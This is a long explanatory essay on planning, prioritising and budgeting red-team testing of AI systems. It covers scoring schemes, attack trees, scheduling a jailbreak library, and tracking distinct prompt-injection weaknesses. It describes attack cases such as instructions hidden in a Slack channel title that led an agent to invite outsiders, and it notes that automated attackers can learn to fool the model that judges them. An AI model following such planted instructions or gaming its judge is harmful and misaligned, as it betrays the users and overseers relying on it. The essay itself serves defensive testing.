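Suppose a team scores likelihood and harm from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means one successful attack a year, and each extra point means ten times as many. A harm of 1 means a loss of $100 per success, and each extra point means ten times as much. An attack that scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for harm succeeds 1,000 times a year and costs $1,000 each time, or $1 million a year in total. An attack that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for harm succeeds once a year and also costs $1 million.

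Multiplying the scores gives 8 for the first attack and 5 for the second, although they do equal harm. Adding them correctly gives 6 for both. Addition works because each step on either scale stands for a tenfold increase, so adding steps is equivalent to multiplying the real quantities. If the top harm score meant $100 million instead of $1 million, the second attack would do 100 times as much harm as the first, but both would still score 6.

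Anthropic describes its scale as logarithmic in spirit, so adding the scores is defensible. But addition works properly only if a step on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same amount. Testing that would require records of how much harm jailbreaks with different scores caused. Until those records exist, a total is best treated as a quick way to sort findings. Scorers should also publish all four scores, since two jailbreaks in the same band may need very different responses.

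0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, uses addition in a riskier way. Its score runs from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

The first three terms in the brackets are the shares of vendors, models and subjects that the jailbreak works on, and the last measures how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak that works everywhere but produces nothing dangerous would score 7 by this formula. Anthropic's scale avoids this by stopping when capability gain is zero. But 0DIN states its weights, so anyone who thinks danger should count for more can recalculate the score.

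Software security has moved away from simple formulas for setting priorities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and its developers changed the method for version 4.0. According to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible combinations of characteristics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked the groups by severity from those comparisons. They then spread the groups over the available scores. This avoids the worst results of adding or multiplying arbitrary weights, but the gap between an 8 and a 9 still doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in harm.

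### Using CVSS for a chain of attacks

A rating for a single jailbreak doesn't account for the steps an attacker has to take before using it. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) propose applying CVSS to whole chains of attack, using an imaginary hospital assistant as their example. They start with a goal an attacker might have, such as interfering with medical treatment, and draw a tree of the possible ways to achieve it.

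They score each step for how easy it is to exploit, using the older CVSS version 3.1:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV reflects how close the attacker has to be, AC how complicated the attack is, PR what access the attacker needs beforehand, and UI whether a legitimate user has to do something. The standard gives a number for each possible answer. An uncomplicated attack over the internet that needs no account and no help from a user gets the highest possible score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89.

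The tree uses the score of the easiest option when an attacker has several alternatives, and the score of the hardest step when the attacker must complete them all. In the hospital example, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model. The five ways to do this score between 2.07 and 3.89, where higher means easier, so this stage scores 3.89. Injecting the malicious prompt also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi then add 3.60 for the harm and round the total up to 7.5 out of 10.

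The tree is useful for comparing defences. Making one of the five ways in harder achieves little, because the attacker can choose another. Strengthening all five reduces the path's score from 3.89 to 1.62, while adding only protections against the malicious prompt reduces it to 2.22. Once the hospital has strengthened all five, requiring a person to approve important actions doesn't reduce the score further, though it might still prevent a serious mistake. A red team could use the same reasoning to find the easiest remaining route after each fix and test that next.

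The scores are much less useful for choosing between attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi put handwritten, disguised and computer-optimised prompts in one category, with a single score of 3.89. A sentence that anyone could type therefore looks as easy as a prompt that takes hours of computing. CVSS wasn't designed to measure this difference, and an earlier study they cite found that its scores varied too little across individual attacks on language models.

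Even whole paths tend to get the same score. Many of the hospital's paths score about 7.5, including some that need completely different fixes. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and recommend paying more attention to the structure of the tree and to how much each defence lowers the score.

Scoring an attack by its hardest step also ignores how many steps there are. If an attack has two independent steps and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. An attack with a single 10% step is ten times as likely to succeed, but both would get the same score. Monitoring doesn't change the score either, because an alert doesn't make a single attempt harder.

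### Why severity isn't enough

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns AI developers against repeating a mistake from software security, where organisations used CVSS scores alone to decide what to fix. A severe flaw may go unexploited or be in a system that attackers can't reach. The article cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced deadlines based on CVSS scores with a decision process that takes more account of circumstances.

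Software defenders can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. A similar system for jailbreaks would help red teams estimate likelihood, the weakest part of the expected-harm calculation. Building one would require good records of which jailbreaks attackers go on to use, and AI providers probably hold most of those records.

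Resilient Cyber also points out that the harm depends on what the model can do in a particular product. An outside rating can help a company decide which jailbreaks to look at, but the company has to work out for itself what an attacker could do with its data and tools.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble gaining outsiders' trust. The article's author is a founding member of a rival scoring project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and suggests that project as the right place for a common standard, but the concern about independence is still reasonable.

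### Justifying the choice of attacks

An outsider can't easily judge a list of attacks, because it's hard to tell what is missing. Starting from the harm makes gaps easier to find. If a hospital's red team says it wants to prevent leaks of patient records, a doctor or network engineer can suggest routes the team has overlooked, without knowing anything about jailbreaks. The team can then explain which attackers could use each route and why it tested some before others.

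A safety case sets out this reasoning formally, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For safeguards against misuse, the argument depends heavily on the assumed attacker. Suppose a developer assumes one person with no specialist training, three months, $10,000 and access to the public app. The developer can reasonably leave out attacks that need the model's weights, but has to test any attack that person could buy or copy. Passing FAR.AI's Minimal Standard wouldn't be enough, because this person might find a new technique in three months.

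UK AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, including which attackers and harms they cover, and describes the safeguards it will use. It then gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

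The order of these steps matters because a developer that chooses its assumed attacker after seeing the test results can describe one that its safeguards would have stopped. Writing down the attacker before testing, with a date, prevents this. The plan for reassessment matters too, because a new jailbreak or a cheaper attack tool can undermine an argument that was sound at release.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, addresses more directly whether testers match real attackers. Signing is voluntary, and the code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. For risks of deliberate misuse, signatories agree to put at least as much skill and effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as realistic misusers could. They also agree to test whether safeguards withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and harmful retraining.

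A fixed set of old prompts would therefore not be enough if realistic attackers would adapt theirs. The code also calls for state-of-the-art methods, so a company can't justify weak tests just by saying its likely attackers are unskilled. But the code doesn't specify who counts as a realistic attacker or how much money they have. Companies still have to defend their own threat models, and two signatories could reach quite different conclusions about similar products.

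### What a report should disclose

During the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic said that governments, outside organisations and its own staff had red-teamed the model's safeguards for a total of thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This is relevant evidence, but readers can't tell from the total whether the testers spent those hours on the right attacks. They could have spent nearly all of them on handwritten prompts, or on automated searches that were unlikely to work.

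To judge the choice of attacks, a reader needs to know which attacker the team assumed and which harms it started from. The report should describe the attacks tried, the number of attempts and amount of time spent on each, and whether the testers could adapt after a failure. It should also identify the version of the system, the active safeguards and any special access the testers had. It should define any success rates and include who or what judged the answers and how often the judge was wrong.

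If the team ranked attacks by expected harm, it should give a range and a source for every input. "Five sophisticated attempts a year" might come from the company's own records, a threat report or one employee's guess, which aren't equally trustworthy. The team should also say which changes to the inputs would reverse the ranking. The company in the invented example could report that simple attacks would come first if they succeeded more than 0.02% of the time.

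The attacks a team leaves out matter as much as the ones it tries. A report on a hosted agent might explain them like this:

| Attack left out | Reason | What would make the reason fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search on the exact model | The assumed attacker doesn't have the weights | Someone steals or publishes the weights |
| Harmful retraining | The provider doesn't let customers retrain the model | The provider starts offering retraining |
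| Automated search lasting several days | The provider bans accounts after repeated alerts | Attackers spread the search over many stolen accounts |
| Instructions hidden in images | The agent reads only text | An update lets it read images |

*An invented example.*

The developer can check each reason again later. A reason like "unlikely in practice" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell when it had stopped being true.

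Some gaps will remain because, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out, safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. The paper argues that developers should disclose such limitations instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of risk. For example, a team that tested an agent in a simulated office should say which of the real office's tools and defences were missing.

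Publishing a working jailbreak makes it easier to use, so a team can publish the type of attack, the effort it took and the results, and give the exact prompts only to the developer and an independent evaluator. Under the EU code, signatories' reports to the regulator include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder to show only the most reassuring answers, and an expert needs only a small sample to notice if the testers' prompts were much weaker than the report suggests.

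## How should a limited testing budget be divided?

Ranking attacks by expected harm shows a red team which ones matter most, but it doesn't settle how to spend the next hour. The team may already have spent weeks on the most harmful attack, or the developer may have no way to stop it. A test prevents harm only if it leads someone to change something, so its value is roughly

value of a test = chance of finding something new × chance of a fix × harm the fix would prevent

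At the invented company discussed earlier, whose AI agent can make large payments, sophisticated attacks do an expected $20 million of harm a year and simple ones $10 million. Suppose the red team has worked on sophisticated attacks for two months, so another day has only a 1% chance of finding a new weakness. If the team finds one, the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it, and the fix would prevent a fifth of the $20 million, or $4 million a year. Another day of testing is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $20,000 a year in expected harm prevented.

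Nobody has tried the simple attacks since the agent's last update. A day spent on them has a 20% chance of finding something new, and the developer has a 90% chance of fixing it. A fix would prevent a tenth of the harm, or $1 million, so the day would prevent an expected 0.2 × 0.9 × $1 million, or $180,000, of harm. The team should spend the day on simple attacks, even though sophisticated ones do twice as much harm. After several days without a discovery, the chance of finding something new will have fallen, and sophisticated attacks may be the better choice again.

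A fix may prevent less harm than expected, because attackers can move to another weakness. A finding can be useful without a fix if it persuades the developer to delay a release or remove a risky feature. But when the aim is to find flaws, a test isn't worth running if no possible result would change anyone's plans. For a team that has to support a claim about security, even a test that finds nothing can strengthen the claim.

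### Choosing from a library of attacks

A team can learn which attacks are likely to succeed as it goes along. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how to do this with a fixed library of 30 jailbreaks, all reproduced from earlier research. For each harmful request, a scheduler puts the attacks in order. The researchers then run them until one succeeds or five have failed. The aim is to find the scheduling policy π that achieves

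maximum over π of Pr[s(q, aₖ) = 1 for some k ≤ K]

Here q is the request, aₖ is the attack that the policy puts in position k, and K is the number of tries allowed, which is five. The function s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scheduler orders the attacks to maximize the chance that at least one of the first five works.

The study compares three signals for choosing the order of attacks. The first is each attack's past success rate, measured on 50 other requests. The second is a ranking by GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, of how well the attacks fit each request, based on descriptions of the attacks and the target. The third is the results on earlier requests to the same target.

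To combine past success rates with new results, the researchers used Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. It gives each attack a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve, and its mean is α / (α + β). With the study's settings, an attack with a past success rate of p starts with

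α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1

The 5 gives the past rate the same weight as five new tries. Adding 1 to each number keeps the starting estimate of an attack's success rate from being exactly 0% or 100%. After each try, α goes up by 1 if the attack succeeded, and β goes up by 1 if it failed.

For example, an attack with a past success rate of 0.6 starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57. After three failures, it moves to Beta(4, 6), and its mean falls to 0.40. An untried attack with a past rate of 0.4 starts at Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43, so it now looks slightly better.

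Before each request, the scheduler draws a random value from every attack's curve and ranks the attacks by those values rather than by their means. An attack that has failed a few times by chance therefore still gets further chances to be tried. In the example, the untried attack would rank above the other one about 28% of the time before the three failures and 55% after them.

The more weight past results get, the more slowly new results change the scheduler's ranking. If past results counted as 50 tries instead of five, three failures would lower the first attack's mean only from 0.60 to 0.56, and that attack would stay well ahead. A low weight makes sense when the target has changed a lot since the team collected its records.

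The policy that used all three signals worked differently. It started with GPT-4o's ranking, which already took past success rates into account, and gave each attack the score

score = (31 − position) + ln[(1 + successes) / (1 + failures)]

New results adjust the ranking gradually. An attack that GPT-4o ranked first would start with 30 points. After three failures and no successes, it would have 28.6 points and drop behind the second-ranked attack, which has 29.

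| Signals used to order the attacks | No filter, first try | No filter, five tries | With filter, first try | With filter, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Past rates and GPT-4o's judgement | 39% | 79% | 5% | 28% |
| Past rates and results so far (Thompson sampling) | 43.2% | 77.6% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| All three | 44% | 79.8% | 14% | 34.6% |

*Share of requests to GPT-5.2 on which an attack succeeded, from Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming.*

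Without a filter, choosing attacks by past success rates alone worked almost as well over five tries as using all three signals. It worked much better than trying attacks in random order, which broke only 19% of requests. A team without any records can still do fairly well by learning as it goes, since Thompson sampling that started with no past results broke 64% of requests.

Past success rates became much less useful when the researchers added Llama Guard, a model that screens inputs and outputs. The attack that had worked best dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the most effective. A tester who kept the old order would have overestimated the filter's protection, finding that five tries failed on 81% of requests, compared with about 65% when using all three signals.

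Better scheduling sometimes saves time without finding many more weaknesses. Another test used a defence called Backtranslation, which works backwards from the model's answer to infer what the user really wanted. Using all the signals raised attack success on the first try from 12% to 39%, but success within five tries rose only from 62% to 67%.

Choosing attacks can take more computing than running them. For GPT-5.2 without a filter, the policy using all three signals spent 11,885 tokens per request on choosing attacks and 2,446 on running them. About 90% of the scheduler's input came from a cache, because most of it was the same for every request. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and both models had the same prices, choosing the attacks would cost about as much as running them. Thompson sampling needs only a little arithmetic, so a team with a small budget might start with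 that.

The savings matter more if a specialist has to check every answer. With Llama Guard in place, using all three signals cut the average number of tries per request from 4.55 to 3.89. Over 100 requests, the specialist would have 66 fewer answers to check.

The method's main limitation is that it maximises successes instead of harm averted. It would rank an attack that gets a rude joke 60% of the time above one that gets a working cyberattack 5% of the time. A team could correct for this by multiplying each attack's estimated chance of success by the harm that a fix would prevent. But the scheduler would still be limited to the same 30 attacks, and changing their order wouldn't help if the target resists them all. It also keeps favouring an attack that has already worked many times, although the developer may learn nothing from another success.

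### Duplicate findings

Repeated success can even be harmful if a developer uses the results for training. In the experiment that Zorz describes, the tool that found more working prompt injections produced the weaker defence, partly because it kept rewording a few tricks. Both tools included checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), which describes one of the tools, had reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

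The researchers behind the experiment built PIPETTE, which gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a technique that hasn't worked before. Attackers who rewrote their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 test tasks against agents trained with PIPETTE. However, PIPETTE also trains agents to check whether each action serves the user's request, so more varied attacks may explain only part of the improvement.

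*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that successful attacks don't automatically make good training data. In one of its results, described in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), when the researchers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

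A red team should therefore count distinct weaknesses as well as successful attacks. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt injection weakness as distinct if it has a new combination of harm, method and place where the attacker plants the text. The researchers built an automated system for attacking agents, in which one part looks for new weaknesses and another follows up promising ones, and tested the parts separately and together.

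| Search strategy | Success rate | Distinct weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| Follow up promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Look for new weaknesses only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Do both | 52.4% | 96 |

*Results from He and colleagues.*

A team that looked only at success rates would have chosen to follow up promising attacks rather than look for new ones, even though following up found fewer than a third as many weaknesses. The combined system did best on both measures, but it may have had the advantage of running twice as many tests, since each part could propose up to eight per round.

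The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. In the same study, PIGuard reduced the success rate more than MELON did, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON eliminated more of the distinct weaknesses (18.8% compared with 12.5%).

Counting combinations can still exaggerate the number of problems. If the same trick works through both an email and a calendar entry, it counts as two weaknesses, even if one fix would stop both. Grouping findings by the fix they need is probably better for planning. The most useful next test is then one that could reveal a problem none of the planned fixes would solve.

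A familiar trick can be worth testing again on a different product. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Essentially the same trick got a fake executive approval past an expenses agent and made a supply agent order 50 times too much. When a trick works on one of a company's agents, the red team should quickly try it on the others, because each success may reveal another product that needs fixing.

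### Time for unfamiliar attacks

Looking for new techniques usually produces fewer successes at first, so a team under pressure may be tempted to stop. Damianakis and Psounis show what the team could lose by stopping. They attacked agents using Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, and sorted the successful injections using a catalogue of 34 techniques.

One strategy kept rewriting an injection already known to work well. It succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios and used 20 techniques, all of them within the first 100 attempts. The other strategy had a model write an injection for every entry in the catalogue, then rework the failures. It succeeded in 42.9% of scenarios but used 31 techniques, 24 of them within the first 100 attempts.

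After 100 attempts, rewriting the known injection was still breaking more scenarios but no longer adding techniques. A team looking for new weaknesses would have done well to try something else at that point. The researchers used the catalogue both to write the attacks and to count the techniques, which may somewhat favour the second strategy. To try to reduce this bias, they had a separate model label each injection with no information about which strategy had produced it.

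A team can protect this kind of work by setting aside time for it in advance and judging it by the new techniques it finds. These studies don't establish how much time is best. He et al., for example, tested their system only with each part alone and with both together. A team might start by giving this work a fifth of its hours and increase the share if the search keeps finding new problems.

Some of that time should go to attacks that no catalogue lists. The system built by He and colleagues could choose which harm to aim for and where to plant the text, as well as how to word it. In one test, it hid instructions in the title of a Slack channel that had no messages. The agent read the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. A team that had only reworded messages would have missed this weakness.

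Testers running a broad search can also abandon a technique too soon. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use a single technique. Once a broad search finds a promising technique, the team should therefore spend some time on that technique alone.

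### Dividing the work between people and machines

Automated attempts can be very cheap. Damianakis and Psounis used about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time per attempt against Qwen3.6-35B. If processor time costs $1 an hour, 529 attempts would cost about nine cents, much less than a minute of an expert's time. The system built by He and colleagues cost no more than $2 per weakness found, by their estimate.

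In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* presented a model trained to automate red teaming. OpenAI said existing approaches couldn't keep up with the need for testing. According to the AI data company Appen, GPT-Red scored 84% in one prompt injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Appen warns against treating this as a general ranking, because the test used predefined scenarios and OpenAI hasn't published the attacks or the uncertainty in the results. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people as a group did better than the automated search. Such comparisons depend heavily on which people and tools take part and how much time they get.

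*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* finds that the success of a jailbreak depends on the gap in capability between the attacker and the target. This suggests that people may become ineffective against future models and that machines will do more of the testing, which is a good reason not to rely on unaided human testers. But the prediction depends on the attacker's capability staying fixed, and a person working with an improving AI tool becomes more capable too.

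Automated attackers have their own weaknesses. GPT-Red settled on a narrow range of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender, according to Damianakis and Psounis. OpenAI's earlier *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) warns that an automated attacker may learn to fool the model that judges its results instead of learning to attack the target. Teams that rely on automation should have a person check some of the reported successes before asking a developer for fixes.

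Automation also works poorly when failed attempts give no sign of progress. *Learning to Inject* explains that a prompt injection may need to make an agent call a particular tool with exactly the right details. Random attempts almost never do this, and an ordinary search has no way to identify which failure came closest. The paper's solution is to train a model by comparing each new attempt with the best one so far. A person could also help by writing one attack that works and having the software vary it.

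*Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for testing image generators. People write prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased images, and software expands these prompts into a larger set. This uses human time for the part that requires cultural knowledge. But the software is likely to miss harms that none of the writers thought of, so it helps to recruit writers with different backgrounds.

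Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to vary prompts, run known attacks and estimate how often a failure occurs, but leave people to set priorities and define new harms. Both are useful for testing in several languages. When they tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals worked surprisingly well in all four, although the safety training had been only in English. Software can repeat such tests in many more languages, but someone who knows the local politics and culture may need to decide what counts as harmful in each place.

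Even when software designs and runs the attacks, somebody has to decide what to look for. The agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues has more than 45 attacks and 450 ways to transform a prompt, which makes over 20,000 pairs before anyone chooses a harm or a language. Testers could use the time that automation saves to investigate the product and talk to the people who will use it.

When budgeting for human testing, planners can also easily overlook the strain on testers, who may have to read a lot of disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need ways to step away from it and support for their mental health. A plan that has someone reading descriptions of abuse for eight hours a day isn't realistic, even if the hours appear to be available.

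### When to stop

A team can estimate whether a search is running out of new techniques by counting those that have appeared only once. Under a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next success will use a new technique is approximately

number of techniques seen exactly once / total number of successes

Suppose a search has produced 200 successful attacks, and four techniques appeared only once. The next success then has about a 2% chance (4 in 200) of using a new technique. If only one attempt in 50 succeeds, the team should expect to make about 2,500 attempts before finding another technique. It can compare that with what it might find by spending the same time elsewhere.

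This estimate applies only if the team continues the same kind of search. A different tool or a new tester could find something immediately. The result can also depend on chance. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports that results varied eightfold with the random starting point across 28 automated test runs against GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. Several short searches from different starting points may therefore be a better basis for deciding when to stop than one long search.

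Before stopping, the team should also find out why its attacks failed. To do this, He and colleagues record whether the agent read the planted text, whether the text affected its plan, whether it called the intended tool and whether the action took place. If the agent never opened the email containing the attack, even 100 failures don't show how it would respond to the instructions, so the team must fix the test before drawing conclusions about the agent.

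Sometimes a developer can't fix problems as fast as its red team finds them. At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams fix them. If a product team already has 30 serious problems to fix, finding a 31st may do little good unless it is worse than the others. The red team might prevent more harm by grouping the existing findings and working out which fix would stop the most attacks.

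### When to test again

A team with ten days for testing should save some of them for after the developer has made fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles", repeated rounds of attacks and repairs, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. Since a fix can create new problems, they suggest that continuous work on both attack and defence may be more effective than a single round of testing.

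After a fix, the team should first repeat the attack that originally worked, then try new versions of the same technique. If the original now fails but the new versions work, the developer has probably blocked a particular wording without solving the problem. The team should also try some unrelated attacks and ordinary requests to check that the fix hasn't weakened another defence or made the product refuse legitimate work.

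A new model, filter or tool is also a reason to test again, and the team may have to reorder its attacks before it does. The most successful jailbreaks on GPT-5.2 were no longer the best choices once Llama Guard was in place. Repeating only the attacks that used to work best could make the developer overconfident in the new filter.

Automation makes frequent retesting more practical. Google DeepMind (2025) built a system to attack Gemini continuously because searching by hand was too slow to keep up with changes to the models.

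Some tests become too easy to guide further work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and Appen notes that scores above 97% no longer distinguish well between models. The team can keep running these tests automatically to catch old problems that return, while testers work on attacks that still sometimes succeed.
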